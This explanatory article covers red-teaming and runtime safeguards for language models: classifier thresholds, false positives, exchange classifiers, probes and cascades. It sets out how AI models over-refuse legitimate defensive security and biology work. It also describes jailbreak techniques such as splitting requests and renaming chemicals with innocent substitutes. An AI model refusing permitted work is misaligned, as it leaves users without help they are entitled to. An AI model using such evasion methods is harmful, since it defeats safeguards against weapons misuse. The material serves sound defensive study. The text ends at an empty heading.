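# Red-teaming AI systems before release and blocking, rewriting or escalating their outputs in use

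## Why AI systems are tested before release and controlled in use

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it produce what its policy forbids. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools, do this before release and invite outsiders to do it too. While people are using the system, developers also run safeguards, which are measures inside or outside the model meant to prevent harmful outputs or limit their effect. Testers look for ways the safeguards fail, but the safeguards also have to work on inputs the testers never tried.

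The main worry is misuse. A model that can teach chemistry or find flaws in software can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) were most concerned about non-experts who could carry out a complex scientific process only with a model's guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, identifies another danger, that a capable model could take harmful actions no user asked for.

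### One request, step by step

A hypothetical company sells schools a chemistry tutor built on a language model that a larger developer trained. The company's policy permits schoolwork and forbids instructions for making chemical weapons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly wants Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising the chemicals under the tightest international control.

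A student asks the tutor why some insecticides are poisonous to people as well as to insects. Before the model receives this text, called the prompt, an input check screens it. The check is typically a classifier, an automated detector that scores text for prohibited content. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the company has set a threshold of 0.8, above which the system acts. The question mentions poison and people, so it scores 0.3 rather than near zero, and it passes.

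The model then drafts its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an output check scores the draft. The output classifier in Sharma and colleagues' system made a new prediction at every token, so it could stop an answer mid-sentence. Some later designs score the response together with its prompt. The student's answer, a paragraph on how these compounds affect nerves, scores 0.4. The system sends it to the student and logs the prompt, the response, the scores and the decision.

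If the answer had scored 0.85, the system would have intervened. The simplest intervention is to block the answer and show the student a notice instead. The system can also fall back, which means sending the request to another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic chose this for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the system tells users that it has blocked their request and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. Other systems rewrite the draft before the user receives it, or escalate the case to a person for a decision.

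Now suppose the harmless paragraph about nerves had scored 0.85. The classifier would have flagged a permitted exchange, which is a false positive. If a different user asks how to make a nerve agent and the model's detailed answer scores only 0.6, the classifier misses a prohibited exchange, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would stop the dangerous answer, but it would also stop every harmless answer that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and a school chemistry tutor probably produces many of those.

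Some false negatives are accidents, and others happen because an attacker uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a system's safeguards. The attacker may disguise the request or, as Kumari describes in *Explained*, start with ordinary questions and move towards the forbidden one over several exchanges. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most or all of the prohibited tasks in a domain. Sharma and colleagues treat universal jailbreaks as the serious case, because a process like making a weapon has many steps, and a beginner who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

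Other parts of this path can fail even when the classifier works. During red-teaming organised by Sharma and colleagues, the classifier flagged harmful text, but an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the flag. As a result, one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

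### Safeguards inside the model and around it

All the checks in the tutor example are outside the model, but developers also train the model itself to refuse. A trained refusal comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of the model includes it, whereas a classifier is a separate component that somebody has to run, pay for and update.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much classifiers add to a Claude model's trained refusals, using jailbreak attempts they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts, while the system with classifiers refused more than 95%. Because the attempts were jailbreaks, the 14% is little evidence of how the model handled blunt requests. Training has also improved since. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier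 GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used different attacks, so their percentages can't be compared, but the rise within OpenAI's own test suggests that a model's trained refusals can still stop a larger share of attacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use several layers of defence. OpenAI combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers and offline detection, which looks for abuse after the exchange is over. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse retrospectively, and says that none of its mechanisms is a perfect defence on its own.

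Early builders of the outer layer could borrow the filters that websites used to moderate posts, but these filters were a poor fit. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explained that they did not distinguish users' requests from an AI system's responses, enforced a fixed policy and ran on small models. The team, at Meta, instead fine-tuned a language model to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard is now an older system, as is the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, which was trained on artificial examples that a language model generated from written rules. Anthropic reports that those classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, with 23.7% more computing and an extra 0.38% of refusals. In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a layered replacement in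 which a detector that needs little computing screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. They ran it in shadow deployment, on real traffic but without acting on its decisions, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, including any flagged by mistake. By September 2026 OpenAI was releasing Astra with a further layer that monitors for unauthorised behaviour whenever the model uses tools, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

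Who operates the outer layer depends on how a product connects to the model. If the tutor company sends its prompts to the developer's own service, the developer can run its classifiers there, and the company has to accept the results. For example, when the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue, but in a product that another company has built on OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

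The company could instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and host it on its own machines. The model comes with its trained refusals, but the company is responsible for any outside checks. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, co-founder of the testing company Gray Swan, says that a third party hosting such a model itself wants to know that reasonable alignment is already built in.

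Either way, the company has rules that no developer will enforce for it. For example, it might want its tutor to refuse to write a pupil's graded essay. Llama Guard suited this need because its list of forbidden categories was part of the text it received, so a company could substitute its own list without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues also cited Meta's guide for users of its Llama 2 model, which advised companies to put guardrails on all inputs and outputs of their products.

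### What testers can find and what a running system can catch

Some red-teamers work for the developer and others come from outside. OpenAI (2025) describes a network of subject experts, research institutions and civil society organisations that probe its models for risks ranging from cybersecurity to societal harms. Ordinary safety tests do not replace red-teaming. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them scored worse under jailbreak attack than in their standard safety ratings.

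The main advantage of testing before release is that the developer still has time to redesign the system or hold it back. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues attacked the company's first-generation classifiers again and found that they could get the model to disguise its answers so that a classifier reading only the output did not flag them. Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed this, so they replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt.

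Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate per query fell by about half. These counts are small, and the old rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding two could be luck. But the new design also removes a known blind spot, which is at least as good a reason to prefer it as the lower rate.

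Testing covers only some of the possible attacks, and the result depends on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version of their system, which had two stages of classifiers, in a bounty programme that paid outsiders for successful attacks. No participant found a jailbreak that made the system answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert red-teamers working outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

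After release, attackers choose the prompts and can try as often as they like. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance of breaking the chemical misuse safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) in one attempt at 1.4%. If each attempt independently had those odds, which is surely too simple, fifty attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of success. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

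A runtime safeguard processes all fifty attempts, including kinds that no tester tried, and somebody reading the log can later notice that they all came from one account. But the safeguard can act only on what it detects, so when a disguised answer about nerve agents scores 0.2, the tutor delivers it as it would homework help.

A weakness can stay open in production after testers have found it. Suppose that in March a red-teamer at a company that makes an AI tutor finds a style of phrasing that gets a forbidden answer in 40 of 50 tries. She writes it up as a finding, meaning a weakness with enough evidence for others to reproduce it. Her colleagues confirm it, judge it moderately serious and schedule a fix for the classifier's next retraining, in June. The tutor goes on sale in April. Until the classifier is retrained two months later, anyone who uses the same phrasing can get the answer,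 and the log records an ordinary exchange with a low score. A manager who reviews only the flagged exchanges in May will find no trace of the problem.

Developers can repair safeguards quickly. After a bypass was reported in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suspended the model under a government order and, within three weeks of the report, trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Outside testers cannot count on such speed. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, says that laboratories listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set the timetable for repairs alone and do not guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI is an interested party, but its own tests make the complaint hard to dismiss. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*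 (2026) describes FAR.AI's attacks on four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

The disputes about severity led to a draft standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published version 1.0 of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

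## Deciding which outputs to stop and how cautiously

A company's own staff and an intruder might both ask a model to scan the company's servers for weak points, so a policy that forbids help with cyberattacks does not settle how to handle the request. Before training a classifier, the developer has to sort such requests into categories and decide which categories to stop. It also has to decide how sure the classifier must be before the system acts, which determines how many harmless requests the system will block along with the harmful ones.

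### Sorting requests into categories

After bringing Claude Fable 5 back in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains the model's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish. Most cybersecurity skills are dual use, meaning that attackers and defenders both need them, so Anthropic did not try to block the whole subject. The categories are prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use.

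Writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, is a prohibited use. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block every such request because the help is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Prohibited uses also include ways of hiding from antivirus software. Defenders regularly use these methods too, but Anthropic prohibits them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

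Developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, counts as high-risk dual use. Security professionals do this routinely when a client pays them to test its defences. Whether a request is legitimate or criminal depends on who makes it and with whose permission, and the text rarely shows either. Anthropic therefore blocks this category too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

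Scanning systems open to the public internet is low-risk dual use, because defenders are the more typical users. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, though it blocks a large fraction out of caution. Fixing a known flaw is benign use because it improves security and offers almost no chance of abuse, so the classifiers are not supposed to stop it.

The risk of searching for new flaws, or vulnerabilities, was harder to classify. For Fable 5, Anthropic treated a search as high-risk if it could find vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, and as low-risk if other models or tools could find them too. This distinction is sound because an attacker gains little from help that is available elsewhere. But a classifier cannot determine from an exchange what other models would have found, and the answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

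For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic set a rule that is probably easier for a classifier to apply. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the files that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of the systems they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. The new rule still blocks some legitimate users, such as an administrator who wants to check a program her company bought without its source code.

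The company with the chemistry tutor can decide hard cases by asking whether an answer would help pupils more than it would help people who want to cause harm. A pupil who asks which cleaning products must never be mixed needs the answer to stay safe. The same answer adds little for someone who wants to hurt people, because the warning is already on the bottle.

### The safety margin

Even with clear categories, a classifier will misjudge some requests near the boundary. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin, deliberately blocking some content that is probably harmless to reduce the amount of harmful content that gets through. The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests, so Fable 5 answers only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

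With the margin, a harmful request that scores somewhat too low can still be blocked, and a weak jailbreak may unlock only content from the margin. Anthropic says this happened with the bypass Amazon researchers reported in June 2026. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for the researchers.

The burden falls on people with ordinary requests, like the pupils whose harmless answers the tutor company would stop if it lowered its threshold to 0.5. Nearly all traffic is harmless, and the number of people affected depends on how much of it scores inside the margin.

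### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, or one in 2,000. It catches 95 harmful exchanges and misses 5, but it also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about 2% of its roughly 5,095 flags are correct.

This classifier is good by most standards, but its flags are mostly wrong because harmful exchanges are so rare that even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 1,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, the same classifier would catch 950 of them, and about 16% of its flags would be right. The share of correct flags therefore depends on the traffic as well as on the classifier. For the same reason, a score is not a probability. In the original example, an exchange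 that scores above a threshold of 0.8 has about a 2% chance of being harmful.

The table below shows the effect of moving the threshold. The middle row repeats the example, and the other two use invented figures to show a typical pattern.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught, out of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
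| 0.8 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 catches 15 more harmful exchanges and adds 4,000 false flags, or about 270 for each extra catch. Lowering it further to 0.5 catches only 4 more and adds 45,000 false flags, or more than 11,000 for each extra catch. A company might accept that many false flags to stop one useful answer about nerve agents, but it would be unreasonable to accept them to stop one ghostwritten essay. A company that forbids both should therefore set a separate threshold for each.

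The right threshold also depends on what the system does after a flag. A weaker model's answer is better for the user than no answer, so more false flags are acceptable in a system that falls back to a weaker model than in one that only blocks. If a person has to review every flag, 50,000 flags would overwhelm most teams.

Changing the threshold cannot reduce both false flags and misses. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that better separates exchanges that should be flagged from those that should not, which usually means clearer rules, better training data or a stronger model.

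### Setting the threshold on real conversations

A developer cannot fill in such a table for its own traffic because it does not know in advance which exchanges are harmful. It can instead calibrate the classifier on a set of conversations that it takes to be almost entirely harmless, choosing the threshold that flags a fixed share of them. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and chose a share of 0.1%. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the hundredth highest score.

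Calibration also makes comparisons between classifiers fair. A classifier can stop more attacks by flagging more of everything, so Cunningham and colleagues set the old and new designs to the same 0.1% flagging rate on WildChat before comparing how well they resisted red-teamers.

For a two-stage system, they calibrated the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when running alone, because it makes the final decision. False flags in the first stage use computing time but don't interrupt anyone, so they set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their red-teaming data.

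A classifier's refusal rate on a calibration set does not carry over exactly to a real product. The older pair of input and output classifiers and the exchange classifier both refused 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic the pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. A product's users ask different things from the people in a public dataset, and two classifiers can react differently to the change.

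Shadow deployment measures the flag rate on the product's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' flag rate of 0.05% comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, when the first stage passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second. At those rates, 10 million exchanges would send 550,000 to the second stage and produce 5,000 flags. The classifier was built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about for innocent reasons. Cybersecurity traffic is harder to classify because harmless exchanges look much more like harmful ones.

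Cunningham and colleagues compared their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first generation. This comparison overstates the improvement, since their own version of the first-generation system refused only 0.073%. The final system also flagged slightly more traffic than the two-stage version before it, which refused 0.036%, but it needed much less compute, and red-teamers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query.

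The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all exchanges that the classifier flagged, whether harmful or not. A false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags. The two are almost equal when harm is as rare as in the worked example. But if attackers sent 5,000 harmful requests in the same period and the classifier caught 95% of them, the flag rate would nearly double, to about 0.1%, while the false positive rate would stay at 0.05%.

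A fall in the flag rate is just as ambiguous. The classifier may be flagging fewer harmless exchanges, attackers may have gone elsewhere, or the classifier may be missing more attacks. To tell which has happened, somebody has to check how many of a sample of flagged exchanges are harmful and test the classifier on exchanges known to be harmful.

### What caution has cost Fable 5's users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure can be much higher than 0.05% even if individual exchanges are rarely flagged. If each exchange had a one in 1,000 chance of triggering a flag, a session of fifty exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one.

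Fallbacks were also spread unevenly across users, which the average doesn't show. Most people who used Fable 5 to write or code saw none, while a biology student would have seen one for nearly every question in her subject. Outside testers found the same unevenness. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Benchmarks contain more science than everyday use does, so the 8% is compatible with Anthropic's figure.

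Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology in Fable 5. The company explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that legitimate research often resembles dangerous research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

Anthropic told frustrated biologists that a broad block had let everyone else use the model sooner. The alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for the weeks or months needed to prepare a narrower classifier. That classifier arrived about two months after the launch, which supports this estimate. Releasing early also served Anthropic's commercial interests, but biologists were no worse off than they would have been during a delay. They could still use the older Opus 4.8, which answered their blocked questions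 anyway.

To narrow the block, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should stop and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and outside experts for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In its own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now go through. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback from Fable 5, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. The 85% covers all biology fallbacks, whether or not the classifier was right to fire, so it doesn't measure the fall in the false positive rate.

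The headline figure for Fable 5.1 has a similar problem. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) gives the same figure as about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different claims, because an intervention can be correct. Some of the fall may come from the new policy on source code, since a search that Anthropic now permits no longer triggers an intervention, even if the classifier is no more accurate. Some may only reverse an earlier rise in false positives, because the classifier that Anthropic added in June had made Fable 5 flag more harmless coding and debugging.

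A test in the System Card provides better evidence. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to select the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower safety margin. Because the sample contains only sessions judged harmless, the share blocked approximates a false positive rate. However, the language model that selected the sessions may misclassify the same borderline ones that the classifiers do.

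Anthropic has used "false positive" in different ways. In its July post, the term includes harmless requests that the safety margin blocks. The System Card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which could exclude harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Comparing two claims about false positives therefore requires checking which requests each one covers.

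### How much harm still gets through

A developer can always reduce false positives by letting more exchanges through, so a reported drop in false positives means little without the false negative rate, the share of harmful exchanges the classifier misses. Anthropic did not publish that rate with the biology update. It said only that it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content.

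For cybersecurity, the System Card comes closer to giving a false negative rate. It reports recall, the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flagged, and a recall of 95% means a false negative rate of 5%. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, so they must have flagged all or nearly all of the examples. This is good evidence that cutting false positives did not create an obvious gap in what the classifiers catch. The test does not measure the false negative rate in live traffic, where attackers adapt their requests to what the classifiers miss.

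The live rate is very hard to measure. In the worked example, only 5 of the nearly 10 million unflagged exchanges are harmful, so a reviewer sampling them at random would have to read about 2 million to expect to find one. This is a good reason for developers to rely on test sets. It does not excuse the lack of a comparison for the biology update, since Anthropic could have run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful examples and published both results.

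### Refusals of legitimate security work

Nearly all these figures come from the company that built the safeguards. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, offers an outside view of over-blocking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Everyone had a legitimate reason to ask, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 together refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least often, at 6.6%.

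The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it), 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, and none about reading logs. Anthropic's 2026 list classes defensive configuration and taking malware apart as benign, so the models often refused work that at least one developer now says it wants to allow.

The team counted refusals with a program that searched the responses for typical phrases, and it included vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional along with flat refusals. In a blog post about the work, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) described the 12.2% as outright refusals and said that vague answers would raise the figure. The paper's definition already includes vague answers, so the rate of outright refusal is probably below 12.2%.

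Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but requests about malware tend to contain more of these words, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap. Their analysis also complicates the idea that particular words trigger refusals. Predictions of refusal based on attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827.

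The finding about permission is more convincing. When students said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, the models refused 21.8% of requests, against 11.6% without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statements and retried the same tasks, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statements probably caused much of the difference. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

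Campbell and colleagues argue that these refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, who can use models without safeguards. The argument is persuasive for routine work like hardening a server, but weaker for vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find, because an attacker refused by Fable 5 has no equally good substitute.

The three models date from 2024, and the study covers the models' own refusals, not blocks by a separate classifier like Fable 5's. Models' own refusals of harmless requests have since become rare, at least in Anthropic's tests. With its production classifiers switched off, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless but sensitive test prompts sent through the API, and 0.34% of them when given the instructions used in the Claude app. If a defender's request to Fable 5.1 is refused today, the cause is therefore more likely to be a classifier than the model's training.

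Neither a model nor a classifier can verify a claim of authorisation in a prompt, because anyone could type it. Campbell and colleagues want systems to rely on authorisation established outside the prompt, and Anthropic has begun to do this by vetting organisations and giving them models with looser safeguards. A small firm's only administrator, who may have no time to apply for vetting during an attack, still gets the more cautious version.

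## Detecting harmful output while it is being generated

Chat assistants usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. To stop a harmful answer, a classifier therefore has to score it before it is complete. This is difficult because an opening sentence about making a compound could lead to a textbook summary or to a usable recipe. Constitutional Classifiers++, the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, scores Claude's answers while Claude is writing them.

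### Generating training data from written rules

A classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Real traffic contains few harmful examples, so Sharma and colleagues generated theirs. They began with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes categories of permitted and forbidden content. Their rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training then wrote prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals from the answers.

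To make the examples more varied, the team translated and paraphrased them and combined them with known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They added ordinary harmless text collected from contractors rather than users.

If the rules described only forbidden content, the classifier could learn to flag any mention of a dangerous chemical. The tutor company would therefore need a rule that permits warnings about mixing cleaning products, and plenty of examples of such warnings. When the company changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for real ones.

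### Reading the prompt and the response together

Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers. An attacker could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a long prompt and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also tell the model to call dangerous chemicals by innocent names, such as those of food flavourings. The response then looked like advice on food to the output classifier, which did not have access to the prompt explaining the substitutions.

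These disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions when it wrote normally, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the model generates its response, the classifier reads the new tokens in batches and scores each batch together with the prompt and the response so far. The system stores its calculations for the earlier text, so it does not reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. Cunningham and colleagues' existing input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier, so they did not need a new training method.

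The disadvantage was that the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair, because it used Claude Haiku 3.5 to read every response, while the old output classifier was a smaller model.

### Passing on only the suspicious exchanges

Checking every exchange with a second language model can be very expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that it could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. In a cascade, the large classifier reads only what a small one passes on, so the average cost per exchange is:

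**average cost = first-stage cost + (share passed on × second-stage cost)**

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + (0.10 × 1), or 0.433 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the team reports.

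Most of the money is therefore spent on screening exchanges that never reach the second stage. Halving the cost of the first stage would save about 38% of the total, compared with about 12% from halving the share of exchanges passed to the second stage.

The formula is less accurate for the overall saving. It predicts that a cascade costs 2.3 times less than running the large classifier on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues report that their cascade cost 5.4 times less than the earlier exchange classifier, but they attribute a threefold reduction to the updated large classifier alone, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade. Their inputs are rounded, and the formula assumes that all exchanges are equally long, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting actual costs.

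OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks the topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines whether content is related to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the biology-related content. A topic filter is probably harder to evade with a politely worded request, but it sends nearly everything a biology student asks to the second stage.

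### Using the model's own activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally has no further use for most of them. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. For each token *t*, it calculates a raw score and converts the score to a probability:

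**zₜ = w · ψₜ + b**

**pₜ = σ(zₜ)**

Here ψₜ is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. The activations at each token depend on the prompt and all the text so far, so the probe scores the whole exchange.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the small Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

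**Smoothing the scores.** A single harmless word can produce a very high score. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

**sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16**

Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2 each. Without smoothing, the single high score would give a probability above 0.99 and stop the answer. Averaging all 16 scores gives about −1.4, or a probability of only 0.20. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well in the team's tests. In use, the finished probe replaces the window with a moving average that gives older tokens progressively less weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

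**Training for unfinished answers.** Each training exchange is labelled as harmful or harmless as a whole, without marking where any harm begins. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give a recipe for a nerve agent, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the opening, because half of the examples that begin this way are labelled harmful. The probe should instead give the opening a low score and raise it when the recipe starts.

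Cunningham and colleagues achieved this by weighting the training error at each token. The weight depends on the smoothed score:

**uₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)**

**training error = Σₜ uₜ × BCE(y, σ(sₜ))**

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard measure of error that grows rapidly as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong. The constant τ controls how much more weight high scores receive, and the team set it to 1.

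In a harmful exchange with only three scored positions, the smoothed scores might be −3, −3 and 2, where the first two positions belong to the harmless opening. If all positions counted equally, the average error would be about 2.07, nearly all of it from the opening, where the low scores were right. With the weights, the last position has 98.7% of the total weight and the error falls to about 0.17, so training hardly penalises the probe for its low scores in the opening.

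If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the last position would again have nearly all the weight, but its high score would be wrong and the error would be about 2.1. This heavy penalty suits streaming because one false flag cuts off the rest of the answer. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

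The best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, almost as few as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 did. But it flagged harmless science questions more often than the external classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block answers on its own.

In the production system, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 therefore scores the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe passes on, and the system combines the two raw scores:

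**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

If the probe gives a raw score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, which the system compares with its threshold. The classifier can therefore correct an error in the probe's score, but only if the classifier is confident enough.

The combination works because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attack exchanges agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers. The team chose the best weights for each combination on the same data they used to measure its success, which makes the results look slightly too good. This is a minor problem because equal weights did nearly as well.

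The table gives the computing cost of each system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with the first-generation design set to 100.

| System | How it reads traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | Separate classifiers read prompts and responses | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads every exchange | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier reads everything and a larger one reads about 10% | 27.8 |
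| Production system | A probe reads everything and a classifier reads about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The compute formula explains the last step well. In the two-stage cascade, the second stage accounted for 23% of 27.8, or about 6.4. The probe made the first stage use almost no compute and cut the share of exchanges passed on from 10% to 5.5%, which reduces the second stage's compute from 6.4 to 3.5. The second stage now uses nearly all the remaining compute, so passing on fewer exchanges would save a lot.

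The 3.5% is a share of the old safeguards' cost, not of the cost of running Claude. Those safeguards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. This fits Anthropic's estimate that the new system adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

### Where probes fail

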